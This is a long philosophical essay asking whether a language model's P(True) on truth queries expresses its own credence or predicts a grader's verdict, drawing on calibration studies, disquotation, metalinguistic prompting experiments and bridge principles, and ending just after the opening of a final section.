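# Whether a Language Model's Probability That a Statement Is True Is Its Own Credence or a Prediction of a Grader's Verdict

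## What a truth query measures and why its meaning is disputed

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. A truth query is a prompt that gives the model a statement and asks whether the statement is true. The model assigns some probability to the answer "True" and some to "False", and researchers usually write the probability of "True" as P(True). Many of them treat P(True) as the model's credence in the statement, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

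P(True) could also be a forecast of a grader's verdict, the decision to mark a statement true or false. The grader can be a paid labeller, an answer key, or anything else that settles whether an answer counts as right. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and most are then trained on people's judgements of their answers. A model could therefore give "True" a high probability because people tend to call such statements true, whether or not they are. This is the verdict reading, and the view that P(True) is the model's own credence is the credence reading. For most statements the two readings lead to much the same number, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle.

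The two readings imply different probabilities for statements that people are commonly wrong about. For example, many people believe that a goldfish remembers things for only a few seconds. In Live Science's *Do goldfish really have a 3-second memory?*, Culum Brown, who studies fish cognition at Macquarie University, says he has met this belief all over the world, but that goldfish remember things for weeks, months and even years. Discover Wildlife's *Do goldfish really only have a 3 second memory?* describes goldfish at Plymouth University that learned to push a lever for food, and to push it at the right hour when it worked for only one hour a day. Discover's *Goldfish may have longer memories than just three seconds* mentions a University of Michigan study from as long ago as 1966 in which goldfish got better at avoiding a shock. If a model's training data covers a large share of the written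 record, it therefore probably includes both the myth and its refutation.

### How a model comes to have such a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, and these next-token probabilities add up to 1. To write a reply, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) describes this loop for students. Every number in a truth query comes from these next-token probabilities.

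A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. At each position in an enormous body of writing, the training procedure adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, so the joke about the goldfish and the article that corrects it are both just text to predict.

A base model continues documents, so it does not reliably do what a user requests. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, addresses this by training the model further on requests paired with good responses. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these examples vary in quality and that a model trained on them alone often misses finer human preferences.

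Developers therefore often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or score the model's outputs, and developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a given output. They then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) follows the same order, from instruction tuning through the reward model to reinforcement learning, and also covers several newer techniques. An RLHF model has thus been trained against an explicit predictor of human approval, whereas a base model has learned from human writing but not from such a predictor.

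### The True/False prompt and its results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave P(True) its usual form. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company, with four sizes of base model, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They had already found that large models give well-calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But a model can do well there just by weighing the options against each other, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could judge a single answer on its own. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" did not work, since both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. So they showed the model one proposed answer and asked if it was true. With the goldfish claim filled in, their format looks like this:

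```
Question: How long can a goldfish remember something?
Proposed Answer: About three seconds
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The text stops at the colon, and the model's next-token probabilities for the two option letters are the measurement. Other continuations also get some probability, so researchers often rescale the pair to add up to 1:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

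If a model assigned a probability of 0.27 to (A), 0.63 to (B) and 0.10 to everything else, P(True) would be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 0.30. Variants that compare the words "True" and "False" instead of the letters use the same fraction. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, tests several of them and says P(True) is still a popular baseline.

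The first results concerned calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Kadavath and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and made two True/False items from each, one with the correct option and one with a randomly chosen wrong option. They sorted the model's probabilities into ten groups of equal size and compared each group's average probability with the share of its answers that were correct. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range, but its probabilities near 0% and 100% were too extreme.

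In such a chart, "correct" means correct according to the benchmark's answer key. The chart compares P(True) with a grader's verdicts, so if the key contained no errors, a model that forecast those verdicts perfectly would look exactly as good as a model with perfectly calibrated beliefs about the world.

The researchers next had the models judge their own answers. A model answered questions from sets such as TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8k (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), then received its own answer back in the True/False format. This proved harder. A model already finds its own answers plausible, so they may lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and what it would reject. In the zero-shot condition, where the prompt contained six hand-written examples but no solved examples from the task at hand, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50%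 for typical answers. The researchers say this prompt was the first one they tried. Despite the poor calibration, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher values to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

Calibration improved a good deal when up to twenty solved examples from the same task were placed before the question. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were then much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

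Adding few-shot examples mainly improved the model's calibration and did much less for its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The examples seem to have corrected the scale of its probabilities without adding much knowledge about the questions. This is roughly what one would expect if P(True) predicts a grader's verdict, because each example includes a verdict from the same answer key and so gives information about how often, and how strictly, answers are marked true. TriviaQA answers are marked by comparing strings of text, so a right answer in unexpected words can fail. But the result also fits the view that P(True) is the model's own credence, since a person with real beliefs also gives better-calibrated numbers after some practice with feedback.

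These findings date from 2022 and concern base models that are small by present standards. A brief test on an RLHF model gave much worse calibration, though a simple rescaling of its probabilities largely repaired it. Later work has made the method look more fragile. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, a 2026 paper on self-verification, summarises several studies of how to elicit confidence from models, all of which found that reliability depends strongly on the wording of the prompt and on how the researcher extracts the number. This fits neither reading well, since neither a belief about goldfish nor a forecast about a fixed grader ought to change much with the layout of a prompt.

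### One paper, both readings

Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) both as the model's credence and as a prediction of a grader's verdict. When they introduce the prompt, they write that if the model does better than chance, and especially if it is calibrated, P(True) "indicates whether the model believes a response is valid". Their glossary gives the credence reading almost word for word, defining P(True) as the probability the model assigns to the proposition that a particular answer is correct.

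The introduction to "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" contrasts P(True) with P(IK), for "I know", which a model is trained to produce as an estimate of whether it can answer a question. P(IK) concerns the model itself, while P(True) concerns the world, specifically whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". The words in brackets make this a question about human opinion. The paper acknowledges among its limitations that pretraining on text is a form of human imitation, and that its analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'".

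In a study of calibration on benchmarks, a model's probability can be described as either its own credence or a prediction of the answer key's verdict if the key is accurate, since its verdicts then match the truth. Good calibration against the key shows that the probability carries information about the key's verdicts. Concluding that the probability is also the model's own credence requires further argument.

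Suppose a model returns a P(True) of 0.3 for the claim that a goldfish remembers for about three seconds. On the credence reading, the model considers the claim 30% likely to be true, and we would expect the same estimate to shape its advice to someone who wants to train a goldfish. On the verdict reading, the model estimates a 30% chance that a grader would mark the claim true. Its advice might then rest on a different assumption, such as that goldfish remember for months.

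The verdict reading also needs a specific grader, and the prompt does not name one. A fish biologist would almost never mark the claim true, while people stopped in the street often would. If the grader represents average popular opinion, a result from Kadavath and colleagues counts against the reading. Their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, when the models could see the lettered options. Calibration was measured against an answer key that rejects those misconceptions. But a defender of the verdict reading can reply that the implied grader is well informed, like the people who write answer keys, and the TruthfulQA result does not count against that version.

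A model's answer also doesn't show whether it believes a myth it repeats. *Truth Forest* (2023), a paper on making models more truthful, lists answers from Meta's LLaMA 2-Chat to questions of this type. Asked what "posh" originally stood for, the model answered "port out, starboard home", a popular story about steamship cabins with no good evidence behind it. The model may have learned the story as fact or reproduced what people usually say when asked, and its answer would be the same either way.

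Researchers were still divided in 2026, though much of the recent work concerns probabilities that a model states in words or numbers, which need not equal P(True). *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for the credence view. The study inferred a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. The share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. Against this view, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2025 work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability. These findings may conflict less than they seem to if coherence improves with capability.

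### Why the choice matters

People use P(True) to decide which answers to trust. A developer may discard every answer that scores below some threshold, or send the doubtful ones to a human. This filter catches answers that the model itself has reason to doubt if P(True) is a credence, and answers that a grader would reject if it is a forecast of the grader's verdict. As long as the graders are right, both kinds of filter do the same job, and a forecast of a careful expert's verdict is useful.

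A forecast of the graders' verdict is misleading when the model knows more than the graders do. If they believe the myth that goldfish remember for only three seconds, a good forecast gives that answer a high score and the correct answer, several months, a low one. The score repeats their mistake in a precise-looking form and adds nothing they could not have supplied themselves. Kadavath and colleagues count cases like this, where an advanced system knows something that conflicts with or goes beyond what humans know, among the most interesting for honesty. If such a system had worked out a fact about fish memory that no biologist yet accepts, its credence in the fact would be high, but it would correctly forecast a low probability that biologists would judge it true.

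## Three questions that sound alike: whether p, whether "p" is true, whether "p" would be marked true

Three questions about goldfish sound much the same. The fish question, "Do goldfish remember things for months?", is about fish. The sentence question, "Is the sentence 'Goldfish remember things for months' true?", seems to be about a sentence. The grader question, "Would a grader mark that sentence true?", is about a person. A truth query is worded like the sentence question. On the credence reading, the model is actually answering the fish question, and on the verdict reading, it is actually answering the grader question.

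Anyone who understands the sentence should answer the fish question and the sentence question the same way, but the grader question can have a different answer.

### Using a sentence and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Goldfish live in ponds" uses the word "goldfish" to talk about an animal, while "'Goldfish' has eight letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. A truth query mentions a statement, by quoting it or printing it after a label such as "Proposed Answer", and then asks about it. This gives the verdict reading some initial appeal, because if the query is about a string of words, the answer might well be about how people treat that string.

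But "true" is an unusual thing to call a string of words. To find out whether a sentence is long, or grammatical, one examines the sentence. To find out whether "Goldfish remember things for months" is true, one examines goldfish. The disquotation schema expresses this connection:

"p" is true if and only if p.

Putting the same declarative sentence in both places gives an instance of the schema, for example: "Goldfish remember things for months" is true if and only if goldfish remember things for months. In 1935, the logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to imply all such instances. Frank Ramsey had made a stronger claim in 1927, that someone who calls it true that Caesar was murdered is only claiming that Caesar was murdered. Ramsey was an early deflationist. Deflationists believe that the instances of the schema cover everything significant about truth, as the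 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) explains. Their opponents also accept the schema, but think truth has a nature that it leaves unexplained, such as correspondence to the facts. An argument that uses only the schema is therefore compatible with both views.

Deflationists also say the word "true" is useful because it lets us endorse claims without listing them, as when someone calls everything Smith says true. Similarly, a researcher with ten thousand trivia answers can paste each one into a single template that ends in "True" or "False" instead of rewriting each as its own question. On this view, the researcher is still asking about the world, and the word "true" in the template is no evidence that the questions are about language.

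### Why the two credences should match

Suppose Anna understands the sentence "Goldfish remember things for months". Let p be the claim that goldfish remember things for months, and let T be the claim that the sentence is true. Since Anna understands the sentence, she knows that it means that goldfish remember things for months, and so she is confident that T and p stand or fall together. They could come apart in only two ways: the sentence is true although goldfish forget, or it is false although they remember. By the ordinary rules of probability,

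Cr(T) − Cr(p) = Cr(T and not p) − Cr(p and not T)

where Cr stands for Anna's credence. If she is certain of the schema's instance for this sentence, both terms on the right are zero and her two credences are equal. If she is a little unsure that she has read the sentence correctly, the gap between them can be no larger than her credence that T and p come apart. With a credence of 0.90 in p and 0.03 in a misreading of this kind, her credence in T must lie between 0.87 and 0.93.

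This argument only needs T and p to agree in truth value, which, as Heck remarks in *Against Disquotation*, almost no one would deny. Philosophers dispute stronger versions of the link. Hartry Field holds that the two claims are "fully cognitively equivalent", roughly that believing one has the same significance for a person's behaviour as believing the other. G. E. Moore had objected to such claims that "'Snow is white' is true" requires a sentence to exist, whereas snow could be white in a world without sentences. Field concedes the point and adds the existence of the sentence as a condition. A truth query meets this condition because the sentence is in the prompt.

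### Sentences that weaken the link

The argument depends mostly on Anna's understanding of the sentence, so it should be tested on sentences that a speaker understands badly or not at all.

Heck gives the example of someone who knows no Spanish and finds "La nieve es blanca" in a textbook's list of facts. She may be 95% confident that the sentence is true, based entirely on the kind of book it is in. She is also sure that snow is white, but she doesn't know that the sentence is about snow. A sentence in one's own language can be just as hard to understand. Most people would take a logician's word for "If there are measurable cardinals, then there are sets that are not constructible", without being able to draw any conclusions from it. In both cases the person has some confidence that the sentence is true because she trusts its source, but no matching credence in what it says. Field handles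 foreign sentences by translation, counting the Spanish sentence as true if it translates into a true sentence that the speaker understands.

Language models could easily be in the position of the person with the textbook. A model might give a high P(True) to a technical statement because it reads like a textbook. If the model could do nothing else with the statement, such as infer something from it or notice that it conflicts with another claim, it is hard to see what P(True) would be a credence in.

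Ambiguity causes a milder problem. "Cranes lay eggs" is true of the birds and false of the machines. A reader who knows both facts but thinks it 70% likely that the writer meant birds should be 70% confident that the sentence is true as the writer meant it. The schema still holds within each meaning, but a P(True) of 0.7 that came only from uncertainty about the meaning of "cranes" would look like ignorance about birds.

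Context similarly affects which claim a sentence makes. If a friend phones from Oslo and says "It is cold here", a listener in Cairo has to take this as a claim about Oslo before he can judge whether it is true. Heck argues that nearly every sentence outside mathematics and the official statements of science depends on context in some way, if only through tense, and that the pure form of disquotation therefore applies to very little. Truth queries are often context-dependent. In the goldfish prompt, the proposed answer "About three seconds" is a fragment that makes a claim only in combination with the question above it. A statement about the world's tallest building can be true when someone writes an answer key and false when a researcher runs the test. Unless the prompt settles such matters, P(True) mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about which claim is in question. When wording is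 loose or vague, it also matters how strictly people apply their words.

Heck also points out that ordinary speakers seldom call sentences true. They say "It's true that John broke the window, but it was an accident", which is about what happened to the window. A truth query that begins "Is it true that" is therefore closer to the fish question than one that quotes a sentence. But for a clear statement in a settled context, the schema gives a speaker who understands it no reason to answer the two versions differently.

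### From "true" to "they would mark it true"

Consider two remarks:

- Goldfish remember things for months, but "Goldfish remember things for months" is not true.
- Goldfish remember things for months, but the graders would mark "Goldfish remember things for months" false.

"p, but 'p' is not true" contradicts itself, because the second half takes back what the first half asserts. "p, but graders would mark 'p' false" is consistent, and a biology teacher might say it about a fact that graders get wrong. The reverse also happens: goldfish do not forget everything after three seconds, but graders would mark the claim that they do as true. No general rule guarantees that graders mark a sentence true if and only if things are as the sentence describes.

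A fair comparison of whether p with whether "p" is true must keep the meaning and context of "p" fixed. Someone in Cairo with a friend in Oslo can consistently say, "It is warm here, but my friend's 'It is cold here' is true," because "here" refers to a different city in each half.

The arithmetic from Anna's case still applies to verdicts. Her credence that the graders would mark the sentence true can differ from her credence in p by no more than her credence that their verdict would be wrong. But knowing English is no longer enough to make that last credence small. She also has to believe that the graders are knowledgeable and careful, and that their instructions don't push them towards the wrong answer. If she thinks they believe the myth, her credence in p should differ from her credence that they would mark the sentence true. This seems to me the central difference between the sentence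 question and the grader question. Teaching the graders a new myth would change their verdicts but not how much the fish remember.

One traditional theory of truth listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the second and third questions harder to separate. It holds that truth is whatever would be acceptable in the ideal limit of inquiry, so it would be incoherent to call a claim false and add that ideal inquirers would accept it. But labellers are not ideal inquirers, so even on this theory they can mark a false claim true.

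### What a verdict could be

"Verdict" can refer to several different things, and a forecast of one may be a poor forecast of another.

| What P(True) might forecast | What decides the matter | What the forecast requires |
|---|---|---|
| The next word of a typical document | Which word tends to follow such a prompt in existing text | A text statistic; no belief about anyone |
| The answer of most people | What a large survey would find | A belief about people in general |
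| A hired labeller's mark | One worker's decision, under written instructions and a time limit | A belief about certain workers and their instructions |
| An expert's judgment | What, say, a fish biologist concludes | A belief about well-informed people |
| An answer key | A stored answer and a rule for matching it | A belief about a document, and indirectly about its authors |

Most people and a biologist might well disagree about the three-second myth, so the labeller's mark could depend on whether she had time to look it up. A good answer key would match the biologist's answer, but if the key had a misprint there, a forecaster who knew about it should predict the misprinted answer.

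Every P(True) is built from next-word probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) calls the probability of a token given its context the fundamental unit of a language model's computation. A program can produce such a probability without having a belief about the statement. For example, a program might count how often "True" follows the words "The proposed answer is:" in a pile of old quizzes, find that it does so 62 times in 100, and output 0.62 for every statement. It would have no view about whether a statement is true or about the people who wrote the quizzes.

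The verdict reading has two versions. On the first, P(True) is a text statistic and it is a mistake to talk of belief. On the second, P(True) expresses the model's beliefs about how the statement would be marked by labellers or experts, or against an answer key. Someone who thinks language models have no beliefs can hold only the first version. But the first version doesn't follow from the fact that P(True) is a next-token probability, since a model might arrive at that probability using information about the statement's subject, about graders, or about which words usually go together. Which rule, if any, turns a token probability into a credence is a separate question.

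### Experiments on questions about sentences

The argument about Anna concerns how a coherent speaker's credences should match. It leaves open whether a language model uses the same information to answer questions about a sentence as it does to write. Linguists have tested this for grammar and word prediction, where they can measure a model's use of language directly and compare it with the model's answers.

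Hu and Levy compared one direct method with three metalinguistic prompts, which ask the model about a piece of language. In the direct method, they gave a model the words "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and read off the probability of "wings". In the first metalinguistic prompt, they asked what word was most likely to come next and then gave the fragment. In the second, they phrased the same request as an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant". In the third, they gave the fragment first and then asked for the best next word, so the question came between the fragment and the answer. A model that did the metalinguistic task perfectly would assign the same probabilities to the next word with or without the question.

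They tested six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, which has had instruction training, and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation, one of which had also had reinforcement learning. There were four experiments:

- Word prediction, with 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from news articles of March 2023.
- Word comparison, with 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
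- Sentence judgment, with 735 pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The prompts asked about each sentence separately, and the models answered "Yes" or "No".
- Sentence comparison, with the same 735 pairs, but with both sentences in the prompt.

The direct method nearly always did best, though the smallest Flan-T5 model, for example, predicted words best when it received the instruction. Every model that beat chance on the metalinguistic prompts did better when it saw both sentences than when it saw only one. Direct and metalinguistic results also matched less closely the further the task was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

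That conclusion seems right, but the advantage of direct measurement is less general than their paper's title might suggest. In a small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.6 on sentence comparison with the direct method and about 0.8 with the prompts. The prompts were also all zero-shot. Model size matters too. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that the gap between the two methods generally shrank as models grew, though in two of the five model families it stayed fairly flat for grammar. They also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of its training and found that its direct word prediction levelled off early, while its answers to the question about the next word kept improving. Smaller models may be bad at interpreting a question,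 which the direct method doesn't require.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took up the matter with 21 newer open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For grammar they used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and computed two preferences for each pair:

Direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

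Prompted preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), after a prompt that asks which sentence is better

They averaged the prompted preference over both orders of the sentences, so that a tendency to answer "1" would cancel out. They used eight prompts, some of which asked about one sentence at a time.

All of the models beat chance with both methods. Models below 70 billion parameters did better with direct measurement, and larger ones did better with prompts. Yet the two methods often disagreed on particular pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only around 0.25. Kappa can be low even when both methods are accurate. If two methods each picked the grammatical sentence 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on 82% of the pairs and still have a kappa of zero. So knowing which pairs a model got wrong under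 one method helped only a little in predicting which it would get wrong under the other.

If a model introspects when it answers, consulting its own knowledge of language, its answers should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues could test this because their set included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On the 294 pairs that left some room for disagreement, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers predicted its own preferences no better than they predicted the preferences of these very similar models. The correlation was significantly lower only between models that were not closely related, by about 0.03. The result was the same for word prediction, tested on four sets of 1,000 items, including one of nonsense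 sentences and one of random strings of words. Those two sets had no right answers, so shared knowledge of the right answers could not hide a model's access to its own preferences.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger, closed models might behave differently. They also discuss earlier work by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than other models could predict it. Those models had been specially trained for this, and the study did not control for how similar the models were to begin with.

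### From grammar to facts

For grammar, these results fit the verdict reading somewhat better than the view that the model reports on its own use of language. The prompted answers were informative, but similar models shared the same information. It may come from the large amount of writing about correct English in their training data. If so, a model asked about a sentence may be drawing on what people have written about such sentences, even when its own usage conflicts with it.

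I would be cautious about extending this to facts, however, because "grammatical" has no disquotation schema. Whether "Every child have studied" is grammatical is a question about words and how people use them, not about children. But for anyone who understands the sentence "Goldfish remember things for months", asking whether it is true reduces to asking whether goldfish remember things for months. A model could therefore be poor at reporting on its own sentences and still be good at answering questions about goldfish.

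There are good reasons to treat a sentence's probability as a measure of a model's grammatical knowledge, at least when the two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but it is a bad measure of factual knowledge. The myth that goldfish have a three-second memory is popular, so a model may well assign it a higher probability than an accurate sentence about goldfish memory that few people have written. If P(True) then favoured the accurate sentence, the mismatch would reflect well on the model. A low correlation between P(True) and sentence probability therefore would not show that P(True) fails to express a credence.

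The study by Song and colleagues still gives a reason for doubt about P(True), because a model's answer to a question about a sentence can rely on different information from the rest of its behaviour. High accuracy does not rule this out, since the largest models in the study were accurate by both methods. Testing P(True) on a factual claim in the same way would require a substitute for sentence probability. The obvious candidate is how the model uses the claim elsewhere. For example, if a model gives the three-second myth about goldfish memory a P(True) of 0.05, one could check whether it also plans a goldfish's training on the assumption that the fish will remember yesterday's lesson.

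## What would make the number a degree of belief

A P(True) of 0.3 is a credence only if it functions as one, which philosophers usually take to require three things. First, a credence is about a proposition, a claim that can be true or false, such as "goldfish remember things for months." Second, it is judged by its accuracy, so it is better the closer it is to 1 for a true claim and to 0 for a false one. Third, it guides choice, and together with a person's desires it explains what she does. For example, someone who has a credence of 0.9 in rain and hates getting wet will take an umbrella.

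Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views of how credence relates to choice. Mentalists think a credence is a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. Behaviourists, who are common in economics, think it is a formal device that an observer derives from someone's consistent choices. Keeling and Street conclude that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean real mental states of the same kind as human ones, because these researchers cite stated confidence and output probabilities as evidence, not choices. But a mentalist still needs evidence from choices, because a state that never affected behaviour would explain nothing.

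### From tokens to propositions

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a next-token probability of 0.7 as an estimated token frequency, "not a degree of belief in a proposition". A model can predict perfectly how often each token comes next and still give a false sentence a high probability, because the sentence is a plausible continuation. To get from token probabilities to a credence, a researcher needs what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle, and they examine three.

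Suppose a model receives the question "Do goldfish remember things for months?" and spreads its probability over possible replies like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure", "Indeed" and other ways to agree | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.12 |
| "Never" and other ways to disagree | 0.03 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 |
| Refusals and irrelevant replies | 0.10 |

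The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes":

cr(p) = P("Yes" | question whether p) = 0.50

Keeling and Street reject it because "Sure" affirms the claim just as well, so there is no reason to count only one of the words. The additive principle counts all of them:

cr(p) = sum of P(t | question whether p) over all affirmative replies t = 0.60

But the model also gives some probability to refusals and nonsense, so the shares for agreeing and disagreeing add up to only 0.75. The normalised principle leaves out everything that is neither:

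cr(p) = affirmative / (affirmative + negative) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) accepts the same formula as a measure of a model's credence, in a proposal called the Minimal Assent Connection. A model minimally assents to p if it gives a high enough probability to "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?" Its credence in p is the probability of all assenting replies divided by the probability of all assenting and dissenting replies. The paper suggests that comparing only "yes" and "no" may come close enough in practice, which gives the P(True) fraction with "yes" and "no" as the answers.

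Keeling and Street think the normalised principle fails too, because of words like "probably". The principle keeps "Yes" and drops "triangle" because "Yes" expresses an attitude to the claim and "triangle" doesn't. "Probably" and "unlikely" also express attitudes, so by the same reasoning they should be kept. But each of these words names a degree of confidence and also has its own probability of being said, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. For example, it is unclear how much a 15% chance of saying "probably" should add to a credence.

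Hofweber and colleagues leave such phrases out because they read "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first half is assent. The second half describes the model's own state and should match the credence. If it helped to define the credence, nobody could check whether the two match. This is a good reason to ignore "I am quite sure", but a weaker reason to ignore "probably", which doesn't contain a plain assertion of p. If a model put 0.90 on "probably", 0.08 on "yes" and 0.02 on "no", their formula would give it a credence of 0.80, calculated from only a tenth of its probability. Prompts that offer only two lettered options largely avoid the problem, but Hofweber and colleagues are wary of forcing the answer, since this slightly changes the model or the text that it continues.

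Every version also faces the difficulty that the probabilities depend on the question's wording and on the temperature. Keeling and Street point out that a model can give different probabilities to the same question if a researcher rewords it, for example to begin with "Is it true that", so a bridge principle has to pick one wording arbitrarily. Temperature is a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before converting them into probabilities. If "yes" is four times as probable as "no" at a temperature of 1, it is twice as probable at 2 and sixteen times as probable at 0.5, so the formula gives a credence of 0.80, 0.67 or 0.94 for the same model and question. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, as the only non-arbitrary choice.

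Even a perfect rule for adding up the probabilities of the ways to say "yes" would not show whether the "yes" answers the fish question or forecasts what a grader would accept, because the rule works the same way in both cases. Keeling and Street mention a 2022 remark by Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Hofweber and colleagues limit their definition to "revealed belief", meaning belief as it shows in answers to questions, and say it won't work for a model that has learned to lie. A model that reported likely verdicts would be a milder case of the same kind, because its answers could differ from what it would act on even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

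### Whether a model's states aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model has no beliefs at all, even if its internal states represent the world. They start from the difference between believing and imagining. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one, but someone who believes it does. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

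1. A belief is a state that is defective if it is false.
2. What counts as a defect in a model's internal state depends on what the model is supposed to do, and its training determines that.
3. A base model is supposed to match its next-token probabilities to the training text, and nothing else.
4. So a state inside a base model is as it should be whenever it helps to predict the text, even if it misrepresents the world.
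5. So no state inside a base model is a belief.

On this argument, a base model may contain a detailed and mostly accurate picture of the world, because this helps it predict text. But predictive accuracy is the model's only standard, so if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, it would count as the better picture. A model trained only on cartoons, for instance, might predict best by representing goldfish as forgetting everything.

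The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet few people conclude that a human belief is correct whenever it helps someone to have children. If brains could acquire states that aim at truth as a means to something else, perhaps training for prediction could produce such states in a model. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that accuracy is then useful only as a means to prediction, but on this account of where standards come from, accuracy in the brain is likewise only a means to survival and reproduction. If their argument does work, the P(True) values in the calibration experiments of Kadavath and colleagues, which mostly used base models, were not credences, however well calibrated they were.

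They think fine-tuning can change this. In RLHF, human raters can reward answers for being truthful as well as helpful or concise. This gives the model's internal states a second function. If that function includes truthfulness, a state is defective when it is false, and so it can be a belief. They think it might also work to connect the model to the world through something like a camera, or to train it on text that developers selected because it was true. The selection has to be deliberate, because text that merely happens to be true would not give the states a new function.

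The obvious objection is that raters reward what looks true to them. A rater who believes that goldfish forget after three seconds will reward the myth. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a comparison to perception. Human sight also shows only how things appear, and philosophers still disagree about whether perception reaches the facts directly. Yet people have beliefs that aim at truth. A state can therefore have truth as its standard even when its access to the facts is imperfect.

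This reply is reasonable, but a person who doubts her eyes can touch the thing or come back in better light, while a model that has only its raters' judgements can't check them against anything else. If the raters share a misconception, more ratings will only strengthen it. The comparison is closer when some of the feedback comes from sources that don't share the raters' opinions, such as a program that either runs or crashes. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) add that different training phases call for different output distributions, which can conflict, so no single target is likely to explain the number.

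A state's function can also differ from what it tracks. A bathroom scale is for measuring weight even if a faulty spring makes its reading follow the temperature of the room. Similarly, fine-tuning might give a model's states the function of being truthful, and P(True) might still follow raters' verdicts. Hofweber and colleagues offer a reason to think that a fine-tuned model can have beliefs, but this does not show that P(True) reports them.

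Coherence doesn't settle the question either, because one would expect coherent P(True) values from a good forecaster of consistent graders as well as from a rational believer. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that aims at truth ought to have coherent credences, meaning ones that obey the laws of probability. They rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce that uses the Brier score, a measure of inaccuracy that adds up the squared distances between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). For example, a model might have a credence of 0.7 that goldfish remember for months and 0.5 that they don't, which add up to 1.2. Its score is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if they do remember and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if they don't. A model with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.32 and 0.72, so it is less inaccurate either way. The arithmetic is the same for forecasts of a grader who marks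 exactly one of the two statements true, so a forecaster also does better with numbers that add up to 1.

### Whether saying "True" vouches for a belief

A person who calls a statement true normally implies that she believes it. This is why, as G. E. Moore noted, nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves can be true together. If language models treated their own answers this way, P(True) would be closer to an expression of belief.

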